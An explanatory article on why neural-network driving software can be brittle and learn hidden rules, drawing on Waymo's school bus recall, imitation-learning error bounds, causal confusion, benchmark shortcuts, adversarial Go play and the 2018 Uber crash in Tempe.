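# Brittleness and Hidden Rules in Self-Driving Software

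## What brittleness and hidden rules mean in driving software

Self-driving software turns a car's sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. Neural networks now do much of this work. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusted using examples, whereas older software followed instructions that a programmer wrote. Software that uses neural networks can drive well for millions of miles and still fail badly in one kind of situation, and its developers often cannot predict which kind.

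On 22 September 2025 a robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo described the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form manufacturers use to report defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A software release that August had changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. It then sometimes classed the waiting car as an obstruction to the bus, and an older feature meant to keep the car out of the way of buses moved it forward. Overall, by June 2026 the fleet had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than Waymo estimates for human drivers over the same distance. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*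 (2026) also found a lower crash rate.

This case involves three problems. The first is failure in unfamiliar conditions. Stopped school buses are common on the street, but they may be scarce in a network's training data, or an update to one part of the software may make them unfamiliar to another part. Tech Brew noted in February 2026 that trouble around school buses is too common to count as an "edge case", the industry's term for a rare and odd situation. The second problem is rules that nobody can read. Nobody at Waymo set out to write a rule for passing school buses, and its engineers identified the behaviour only after such events had become more frequent. The third problem is that averages can hide failures. Waymo knew of no collision from this behaviour, so it would not show up in a count of crashes.

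### From sensors to steering

Driving software of any design has to perform the same sequence of tasks, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) divides into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Cameras record colour and can detect signs and traffic lights. Lidar measures distance by bouncing laser light off surfaces, and radar measures speed and works through rain and fog. Many cars also compare these readings with a detailed stored map to work out their position.

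Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, such as a stationary bus ahead with its red lamps flashing. Prediction estimates where each road user will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed for the car, and control converts that path into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

Each step builds on the one before, so an early mistake can affect every later step. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, which can lead to a wrong path and then a collision even though the planner worked correctly. In the school bus case, the car slowed, so perception had probably registered the bus. The change Waymo identified was in the next step, prediction.

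### Hand-written, modular and end-to-end software

The oldest way to carry out these steps is to write them as code. The programmer of an automatic brake decides at what distance and speed the car should brake, and a colleague can read that line and test it. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) uses braking to show that the designer of a learned system makes no explicit decision about how the vehicle will respond. Its response is determined during use, after testing and certification are over. Hand-written code is also limited because traffic keeps producing new situations, and engineers can spend years adding rules for rare ones.

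A modular system keeps perception, prediction and planning as separate parts but lets some or all of them learn from data. Engineers can test perception alone by comparing its output with a scene whose contents they know, and after an error they can look for the part that failed. The drawback is that someone has to choose what information each part passes to the next. Kapse points out that a perception module typically passes on a box and a class label and discards the rest of the scene. For example, a box labelled "pedestrian" doesn't record which way the person is looking.

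An end-to-end design removes those joints by using one trained network to turn sensor data into a planned path or driving commands. The idea dates from 1989, when a small network named ALVINN steered a vehicle using a camera image and a laser range finder. Tesla brought it to a mass-market product in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe that version as replacing thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network. Designers no longer have to guess what the planner needs to know, but they lose most of the places where they could look for the cause of a bad decision.

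In 2026 the leading developers differ on how far to go with end-to-end networks. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's hybrid system. One large network fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects. A second, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes such as a vehicle on fire. A third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path. A separate layer then checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). That layer is also AI-based, so it may contain learned rules of its own.

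Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems cannot meet the company's safety requirements at its scale of operation. Axios added that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with its head start, and that Waymo's argument does not settle the debate. Nebot and Berrio Perez, by contrast, think early experience indicates that end-to-end learning can handle rare situations, and they expect it to dominate commercially.

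Part of this disagreement is over the meaning of "end-to-end." Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, uses it for a way of training in which corrections pass back through every part of the software, however many parts there are. Waymo's hybrid is end-to-end in that sense. Wayve depicts its supposedly single network as containing a "safety expert" subsystem. For a tester, the label matters less than whether the software produces intermediate outputs, such as a list of detected objects, that someone can check.

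### What training puts into a network

The smallest possible driving network has one adjustable number, or weight, *w*. Its input *x* is how many metres the car has drifted from the centre of its lane, and its output is a steering correction of *w* × *x* degrees. In the training example, a human driver who had drifted half a metre steered back by 2 degrees. If *w* starts at 1, the network outputs 0.5 degrees, which is 1.5 degrees too little.

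The training program squares this error and works out which change in *w* would shrink it. It then moves *w* a small step in that direction. With *y* for the human's correction and *η* for the step size, the rule is

*w*(new) = *w* − *η* × 2*x*(*wx* − *y*).

With a step size of 0.1, *w* goes from 1 to 1.15. After enough repetitions it settles at 4, which reproduces the driver's 2 degrees.

Nobody typed the 4, but a reader can still translate it into a sentence, "steer back 4 degrees for every metre of drift", because there is only one weight and the meaning of its input is plain. With more weights, this soon becomes impossible. ALVINN's 30 by 32 camera values, 8 by 32 range values and one further input unit fed 29 middle units, which fed 46 outputs. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 36,627 weights. No single weight stands for a kerb or a lane line. The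 vehicle's behaviour comes from all of them together, and an engineer could not tell from a printed list what the vehicle would do at a fork in the road.

A learned rule is a regularity in a trained network's behaviour that no programmer wrote down. It is hidden because engineers can inspect the network's weights but can't read the rule from them. In older software, programmers chose the fields that described a vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Understanding AI describes a Waymo research system that represents each object as a string of numbers, in a format that is also learned in training. If the system also produces a readable list of objects, an engineer can confirm that it found the pedestrian, but why the car then slowed, or failed to, may still depend on unlabelled numbers.

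Modern driving networks learn in two stages, as Nebot and Berrio Perez explain. In imitation learning, the network learns to predict what human drivers did, much as in the example above. In reinforcement learning, it drives, often in simulation, and a scoring formula rewards outcomes such as wide safety margins and smooth braking. The developers choose the examples and the scoring formula but not the rule the network learns, and many different rules can score equally well on the same examples. For example, the one-weight network learned only from a drift of half a metre, yet it will output a correction of 12 degrees for a drift of 3 metres, though no human driver showed it whether that is sensible.

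### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

The training distribution is the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones the system meets in use. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* gives the example of a fleet that learned to drive in one city and then moves to another with different types of bus.

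The operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the developer intends the system to work. People define it in words and can change it quickly. Because some Waymo cars could slow down and then drive into standing water, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the resulting recall. A car can be inside its operating domain, on a permitted street in permitted weather, and still meet something that its training data barely contained.

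All the systems discussed so far are narrow AI, meaning AI built for one kind of task. The term describes a system's scope, not its skill. A driving system that uses general knowledge from a model like Gemini is still narrow, because it uses that knowledge only to drive.

How much a failure matters depends on whether a person can catch it. In driver assistance, a human must supervise and take over when necessary. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance, even though it can handle a whole trip through a city. In driverless operation, no human in the car is responsible for driving. Lohn observes that an unreliable component is easier to tolerate in driver assistance, because the software can hand control to a person. As automation increases, the software can rely less on this handover.

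A brittle system, in the usual sense, performs well in familiar conditions but fails suddenly and severely in different ones. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, traces brittleness to an inability to adapt outside a narrow set of assumptions. Cummings, who later served as NHTSA's senior safety adviser, explains it with a distinction from cognitive science between bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from the senses, and top-down reasoning, which fills the gaps from expectation and experience. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a human driver infers the rest from the visible pieces, but a vision network that has learned the pattern of edges in a clean marking receives edges that no longer match it. A branch across a traffic sign causes the same problem.

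On this account, networks do best where uncertainty is low, such as when keeping to a well-marked lane on a sunny day, and worst where signs conflict or another driver's intentions are unclear. Cummings doubts that more data will solve this. Engineers who collect examples of half-hidden signs fix only that problem, and they have to start again for each new sensor or setting.

The definition of brittleness has held up better than Cummings's diagnosis that machine learning fundamentally lacks top-down reasoning. Developers have since put models into cars to do something close to that reasoning. Waymo, for example, uses its Gemini-trained component to interpret scenes far outside its standard training data. The gap may be smaller now than it was in 2021, but the industry does not regard it as closed. Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that even a newly licensed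 16-year-old can reason through unfamiliar situations, whereas trying to collect every odd case in advance does not work.

Lohn objects to the word "brittle" because it implies that a component works very well within some bounds and breaks readily beyond them, and he argues that neither is certain for neural networks. Even on pictures of the kind they had trained on, the best image classifiers of 2020 made more than one error in a hundred. A camera system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so that error rate would mean at least 360 mistakes an hour. To keep to one failure in a thousand hours, the loosest level in the aviation standards Lohn surveys, the system would need an accuracy of about 0.99999997 per image. A high test score therefore doesn't show that a component is safe. The comparison is harsh, though, because a car combines many images and several sensors,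 and Lohn notes that a system can be more reliable than its parts.

The bounds are unclear too. In Lohn's experiments, accuracy fell gradually as the inputs moved away from the training data, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of humans. If driving networks behave the same way, a tester cannot find a sharp line between safe and unsafe inputs, and has to measure how fast performance declines in each direction.

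Gradual decline and sudden failure can both be real, however. Lohn's curves are averages over many images, while a car must either wait or go. A small change in an estimate can cross the threshold between the two and make a car stopped behind a school bus start moving.

### Where the fault lay

Public records of an incident usually show what the car did, but often not whether the fault lay in a learned network, hand-written code, a map or a remote human. In the school bus recall, Waymo named a changed prediction method and a feature for yielding to priority vehicles, without stating whether either was learned or hand-written. The field for the cause of the defect is blank on that recall's form and in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers the flooded roads. The interim remedy for the flooded roads involved the maps, but what a company can change quickly may not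 be what was wrong.

Similar outcomes can also have different causes. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, another Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars from a distance: was this a school bus with active signals? An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. To a bystander, this would have looked much like the September event. The preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) includes a human mistake, though the software had left the question to a human. Most of the school bus violations came after Waymo said it had updated every car. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that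 NHTSA opened a query into their causes in November 2026.

Even a company's own explanation may not show whether a faulty behavior was learned or programmed. The robotaxi company Cruise blamed a March 2023 collision with an articulated bus on a model that had estimated the position of the bus's rear end from the dimensions of a normal bus. IEEE Spectrum attributes the error to a network with outdated training. That is plausible, but a programmer could have written the same assumption by hand. Unless a developer or an investigator identifies the component responsible and how it came to behave as it did, an incident is evidence about the software, the map and the remote staff together.

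## Why a capable driving system fails outside its training data

Several mechanisms make driving software brittle, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

### Rare situations barely affect training

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error over the training examples. A situation that makes up a share *p* of those examples adds only *p* times its own error to that average, even if that error would be very dangerous on the road.

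The one-weight steering network shows how small the effect can be. Suppose the right correction is 4 degrees per metre of drift on a dry road but 1 degree per metre on ice, and that one training example in a thousand comes from ice. If every example has a drift of half a metre, the average squared error is

0.999 × (0.5*w* − 2)² + 0.001 × (0.5*w* − 0.5)².

The average squared error is smallest when *w* is 3.997, where it is only about 0.002. Yet the trained network steers almost four times as sharply as it should on ice.

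A larger network could use a separate weight for ice, but that weight would change slowly during training. With the step size of 0.1 from the earlier example, each training step closes 5% of the gap between the ordinary weight and its best value, so the gap halves in about 14 steps. The gap for the ice weight closes at one-thousandth of that rate, so halving it takes nearly 14,000 steps, and training may end before then. Developers can make rare examples count for more, but only if they know which ones to pick.

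Real driving data is also unbalanced. About three-quarters of the scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, are straight driving. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this collection to compare the paths planned by a network named VAD-tiny with those the human drivers took. The average gap was 0.75 metres on straight stretches and 1.07 metres in turns, even though turns are a routine part of driving. A larger error is not always more dangerous, however, because the planned paths hit something less often in turns (0.29% against 0.48% on straight stretches).

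### Small errors compound

A driving network's mistakes affect the images it receives next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next. If the network steers slightly wide, the camera shows a view from nearer the kerb. Careful human drivers rarely produced that view, so the network has few training examples of it, and its next error is likely to be larger.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the penalty for the resulting mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a trip has *T* decisions, each with a penalty of at most 1, and the network errs with probability *ε* at each decision while it stays in situations the human driver would have reached. The trip's total penalty then exceeds the human's by at most *T*²*ε*. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to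 No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) described a training method that reduces this growth to the order of *Tε* when the driver can recover from mistakes.

With *ε* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the two formulas give

*T*²*ε* = 100² × 0.001 = 10 and *Tε* = 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

For a trip twice as long they give 40 and 0.2.

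These are upper bounds, and actual performance may be much better. Even if the network got every decision wrong after its first mistake, it would make about 4.9 wrong decisions in 100 on average, roughly half the quadratic bound. A car that usually returns to its lane after a mistake would make fewer. The quadratic bound is also useless for trips of more than 1/*ε* decisions, here 1,000, because it then exceeds the number of decisions.

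Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A network first learns from human driving. It then drives by itself while the program records the situations it gets into, and a human expert labels each one with the right action. The developers add these examples to the data, retrain the network and repeat the process. The data then includes what the car sees when it is too near the kerb and how to steer back.

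The full bound for DAgger is *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the trip if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. *u* may be about 1 for a slight drift, but it could be as large as *T* for pulling out in front of a lorry, which would bring the bound back to 10. Here *ε* is the network's error rate in situations it gets into itself, which may be higher than its error rate on the human's route. The hundredfold gap between 10 and 0.1 is therefore the best case for DAgger.

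Theorists still disagree about how much of the problem is inherent in imitation. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that plain imitation, without further help from the expert, can keep error growing only linearly with the length of the trip. Their analysis uses a training penalty based on the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the expert's action, and a single network that makes every decision in the trip. It also assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. When experts vary, as human drivers do, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable.

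Steering adds another difficulty because it can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors in such tasks can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where small disturbances die away on their own. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that the setting of Foster and colleagues is poorly suited to continuous control. The paper proposes that the network commit to short sequences of actions and that developers collect demonstrations that stray from the expert's usual path.

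Despite the dispute over growth rates, much of this work favours data that shows how to recover when something goes wrong. Reinforcement learning supplies some of this data, because the network trains on the consequences of its own mistakes.

### Shortcuts and causal confusion

A shortcut is a learned rule based on a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not cause it. ALVINN, a steering network from 1989, learned to rely on grass verges in this way. Researchers call it causal confusion when a network that imitates an expert relies on such a cue instead of the actual reason for the expert's action.

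de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network sees the road and the dashboard, and an identical one sees only the road. In the recordings the light is an almost perfect guide to whether the driver is braking, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it never starts braking, because the light stays off until something else applies the brakes. The second network has less information and has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

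The dashboard light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues measured the same effect in simpler tasks. They trained networks to imitate skilled play in several control problems and Atari games, with and without an indicator of the player's previous action. In Pong, the networks given the indicator predicted held-out recordings better but scored worse when they played. Across the tasks, networks with the indicator either needed far more demonstrations to catch up or never did.

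De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network given the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than one without them. But when the networks drove, the one without past positions went 86% further, needed fewer than half as many interventions and had about half as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely between runs. A car's recent path largely indicates what the driver is doing now, so the network can score well by continuing that path without learning why the driver would change course.

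Collecting more of the same recordings would not separate the cause of a driver's action from a cue that merely accompanies it. De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then chose a subset by asking an expert about situations where the versions chose different actions, or by letting the versions act and scoring the results. With *n* inputs there are 2*ⁿ* subsets, or 1,024 for ten inputs. The method also needs inputs that correspond to separate features of the scene, and a camera image is not divided that way.

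Driving benchmarks can reward shortcuts without anyone noticing. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes a small network that used only the car's own motion and past path, with no camera or lidar data. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of methods that used such data, but it did worse on collisions.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path as well. Their network received only speed, acceleration, heading and a route command such as "turn left". Its average error was 0.35 metres, against 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD, two leading camera-based systems that also received the car's motion. The network left the road more often than UniAD, but the usual scores did not measure that.

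Even if a blind network can pass a test, other networks may pass it by using their cameras. To check whether VAD did, Li and colleagues gave it blank images. Its perception collapsed but its planned path hardly changed, which showed that it had learned to plan largely without its cameras. When they instead set its speed input to 100 metres per second, it planned wildly impractical paths.

Benchmark designers responded with NAVSIM, which leaves out the easiest scenes and scores four seconds of simulated driving for safety, progress and comfort. A network given only the car's motion and route command scores 66.4 out of 100. In *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026), however, a network with no view of the current scene scored 91.1. It received stored camera data from earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot, which showed the road layout but none of the present traffic.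 The same design with working cameras scored 93.7. The network without cameras drove more cautiously, and the car's initial speed and braking were often clues to what was coming. Its score fell much further on Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the car's actions change what happens next over a longer route.

### An attempt to remove shortcuts

Tang and colleagues designed CausalVAD to reduce causal confusion inside the network. Their method borrows a formula from statistics, the backdoor adjustment:

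*P*(*Y* | do(*S*)) = Σ *P*(*Y* | *S*, *z*) *P*(*z*).

Here *S* is something in the scene, *Y* is the car's response, and *z* is the context, such as a junction or an open road. The word "do" means *S* is set from outside, as in an experiment, instead of appearing in its usual context.

Let *S* be another car braking and *Y* be the human driver slowing down. Suppose junctions account for 90% of the recordings of a braking car but only 20% of all driving. If drivers slow in 95% of the junction cases and 60% of the others, the overall rate of slowing in ordinary training data is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 91.5%. The adjusted rate weights each context by its share of all driving, which gives 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 67%. A network that learned only the unadjusted pattern might treat a junction itself as the reason to slow. It could then brake at empty junctions and react sluggishly to a braking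 car elsewhere.

Nobody can list all the contexts in real traffic, so CausalVAD approximates them. An existing network processes the training set, and a clustering program groups the network's internal descriptions into 19 typical patterns of objects, road features and movements. Added modules then estimate how much of each description merely reflects its context and remove that part.

| Test | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
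|---|---|---|
| Average error on nuScenes | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Collision rate on nuScenes | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| Average error with speed input set to zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| Average error with speed input set to 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 6.01 m |
| Routes completed successfully on Bench2Drive | 14.18% | 19.42% |

CausalVAD weakens some shortcuts but is far from eliminating them. Its improvement in ordinary conditions is large, but when the speed input is set to zero, its error grows about ninefold, nearly the same proportion as VAD-tiny's. Some increase is reasonable because any planner needs to know the car's speed, but CausalVAD still depends on it strongly. It also succeeds on only one in five Bench2Drive routes, while another recent model, DriveMoE, succeeds on 48.64%.

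Other developers have tried to get networks to reason about causes in words. But Oh and Lee (2026) found that one such technique acted as a new shortcut, as they report in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even without an obvious false cue, training data can fail to settle which rule a network learns. Researchers call this underspecification.

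Even a steering network with only two inputs can fit its training data in many different ways. Suppose one input is the car's drift as measured by its camera, and the other is the drift calculated from a stored map. In the training data, both inputs are always half a metre and the right correction is 2 degrees. The network multiplies the inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the results, so any two weights that sum to 4 fit the data perfectly.

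Because the inputs are equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. A network that starts with weights of 1 and 0 ends at 2.5 and 1.5, while one that starts at 0 and 1 ends at 1.5 and 2.5. They behave identically until snow hides the lane markings and the camera reading drops to zero. One then steers by 0.75 degrees and the other by 1.25, when both should steer by 2. Developers normally set the starting weights at random, so they get one network or the other by chance.

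In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated this in networks of practical size. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. The classifiers' accuracy was almost the same on the standard test but varied far more on distorted images, such as pixelated ones. The team found similar behaviour in medical and language systems.

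An ordinary test cannot reveal the differences between such networks because, as Lohn points out, testers almost always draw the held-out examples from the same pool as the training examples. A retrained driving network can match its predecessor's score on that pool and still behave differently in snow.

### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

The board game Go is a good test of whether enough skill can rid a system of such gaps, because its rules never change and programs have long played it better than any human. KataGo, one of the strongest programs, learned by playing against itself.

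Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat it. Its main trick was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

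KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested that defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Each gave some protection against known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained specifically to beat it. The new attacker won 91% of games against the version of KataGo trained on the added positions, and attackers won most games against the other defended programs. Many of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

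KataGo's record shows that a system can play at a superhuman level against ordinary opponents and still have a large, simple weakness. Other drivers, unlike KataGo's opponent in this contest, do not usually search for a car's weaknesses, so the record does not show how often a driving network would meet its own blind spot by accident.

### Hand-written rules are brittle too

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, while the car was doing 44 mph.

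| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
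| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

Whatever caused the labels to change, rules in the software's design made the changes dangerous. The software had detected something moving steadily across the road, but each time the label changed, it discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It assumed that an object labelled "other" would stay still, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane.

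Even if the software had labelled Herzberg correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It could also predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, which it never did for Herzberg.

In an emergency, the software waited one second before acting if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. If the crash was still unavoidable within those limits after the delay, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact, and left any further action to the operator.

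Uber later let braking build up faster, raising the limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit and no delay, braking at 7 metres per second squared starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the speed at the point of impact from 39 mph to roughly 23 mph. This simple estimate ignores any lag in the brakes.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own software was driving.

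*Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019), a blog post by a Google employee who disclosed that Google's parent company owns Waymo, criticises the one-second delay in particular. It argues that a system with so many false alarms was not ready for public roads. It also suggests, less confidently, that the software acted only on each object's most likely path, ignoring a substantial chance that the object would do something else.

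Because these rules were written down, engineers could at least find and change them. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften a crash, and kept an object's past positions when its label changed. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018, the simulated car recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran the test itself, and because the new software included other changes, the result does not show how much each repaired rule contributed.

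The software in the Tempe crash and the imagined steering network on ice fail in similar ways. The Tempe programmers didn't account for pedestrians away from crosswalks, and ice had almost no influence on the steering network's training. Developers who replace written rules with learned ones no longer have to foresee every case by hand, but they still have to supply the missing cases somehow.

### Whether more data and larger models are a cure

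Many developers expect scale to solve most of these problems. A larger data set contains more rare situations, and a larger network has more capacity to treat them separately. A lower error rate also reduces the compounding of errors, since the bound *T*²*ε* falls in proportion to *ε*.

Waymo's research gives this view some of its best support. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh and colleagues (2025) trained networks of different sizes on up to 500,000 hours of driving. Prediction error fell as a power law of the computing used for training, so each tenfold increase in computing cut the error by a similar proportion. Results also improved in simulations where the network's choices affected what happened next. This matters because networks that rely on shortcuts often predict recorded driving well but drive badly. The researchers also found that the network should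 grow about 1.5 times as fast as the data set to make the best use of extra computing.

Average error can fall while errors in rare situations barely change. At an average of 25 mph, 500,000 hours of driving data covers 12.5 million miles. A situation that occurs once in a million miles would appear about a dozen times in that data, while a fleet that drives 271 million miles would encounter it about 271 times. Developers can search their recordings for such situations and give them more weight in training, but this helps only with the ones they think to look for.

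*DriveZero* (2026) goes further than Waymo's study. It describes a camera-only network that learned from a planner trained by reinforcement learning, without human paths to imitate. The network scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, matching the human driver, and a scaled-up version was the first end-to-end model to beat the human score. Learning without human paths also avoids some weaknesses of imitation.

The component scores make that victory weaker evidence of safety. The human driver has a perfect score for avoiding at-fault collisions and for staying on the road, and 87.5 for progress. The larger DriveZero model scores above 99 on both safety measures and 92.5 for progress, so it won by getting further in the four seconds. On the same test, NAVSIM, Löwens and colleagues reached 91.1 without showing their network the current traffic. A model could be much better than its predecessors at reacting to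 other road users and still score barely higher on this benchmark.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 99.6% of trials on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated robotics benchmark that varies conditions such as lighting and camera position. The model needed only suitable instructions, not training for the task. If general models can do this in traffic, and fast enough, many situations unfamiliar to today's driving networks may stop being a problem.

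The same study nevertheless calls causal confusion a standing hazard of imitation learning, and it proves that one form of it survives any amount of data. Guo and colleagues wanted a small network to correct a large robot model. A human operator occasionally took over, and the small network learned the difference between the human's action and the large model's:

correction = human action − model's action.

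When the small network received the large model's action as an input, it could cancel that action by copying it with the sign reversed. It then had to learn the human's entire action from a few examples, without the benefit of the large model's skill. More examples would not change this, because the cancellation is an exact solution of the training problem. The fix was to stop giving the large model's action to the small network. After two hours of human data, success at plugging a connector into a socket rose from 10% to 53.3%. The proof covers only this arrangement, so more examples might still remove other shortcuts in a driving network.

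Much of the dispute therefore depends on what the additional data contains. In the two-input steering network, a million more clear-weather examples would not change the difference between the weights. Some examples with snow over the lane markings would, given enough training, bring the weights to 0 for the camera and 4 for the map. The network would then steer correctly in snow but go wrong wherever the map was out of date.

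## Finding the rule a network has learned

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network called ALVINN to steer a Humvee. He would drive for a few minutes while the network learned from his steering, then let it take over. This went well until the Humvee approached a bridge and suddenly swerved. He avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* recounts that he found the cause only after extensively testing how the network responded to different images. The network had been using grassy roadsides to work out the direction of the road, and that rule failed at the bridge.

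He could not have learned this from the swerve alone. The network might have reacted to a railing, a shadow, a change in the colour of the surface or the missing grass, and each would explain a single swerve equally well. But these explanations predict different behaviour in other situations. For example, a network that steers by grass should also go wrong in a car park, and should follow a strip of grass that leads away from the road. Finding a learned rule therefore means finding a description that is short enough to understand and correctly predicts what the network will do in untested situations.

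ALVINN was small enough for its designer, Pomerleau, to read parts of it directly. *ALVINN*, the paper that introduced the network, shows the weights of individual middle units as pictures. When all the training roads had the same width, a typical unit responded to whole roads in one to three positions. When the widths varied, a typical unit responded only to the left edge of the road. The design was the same in both cases, so the training images had determined the rule. However, each picture covered only one unit, and the steering came from 29 units together. At a fork, the network could produce two very different directions and swing between them.

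Pomerleau had also guarded against one shortcut in advance. An input unit indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and an output unit had to indicate the same for the current image. Because the answer rarely changes between images, the network could have learned just to copy it. Pomerleau prevented this by giving that input random values early in training, but he had not anticipated the shortcut involving the grass.

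### Changing the input

The most direct method, which Pomerleau used, is to change something in the input and watch the output. It needs no access to the network's internals, and it tests cause and effect because the engineer changes one thing and holds everything else fixed.

In an early test of this kind, Pomerleau replaced the laser range finder's readings with a constant image showing no obstacles, and ALVINN drove no worse. Yet the pictures of the network's weights showed that the range finder did contribute to the choice of direction. The test therefore showed only that the network could drive on that road without the range finder's readings, not that it made no use of them.

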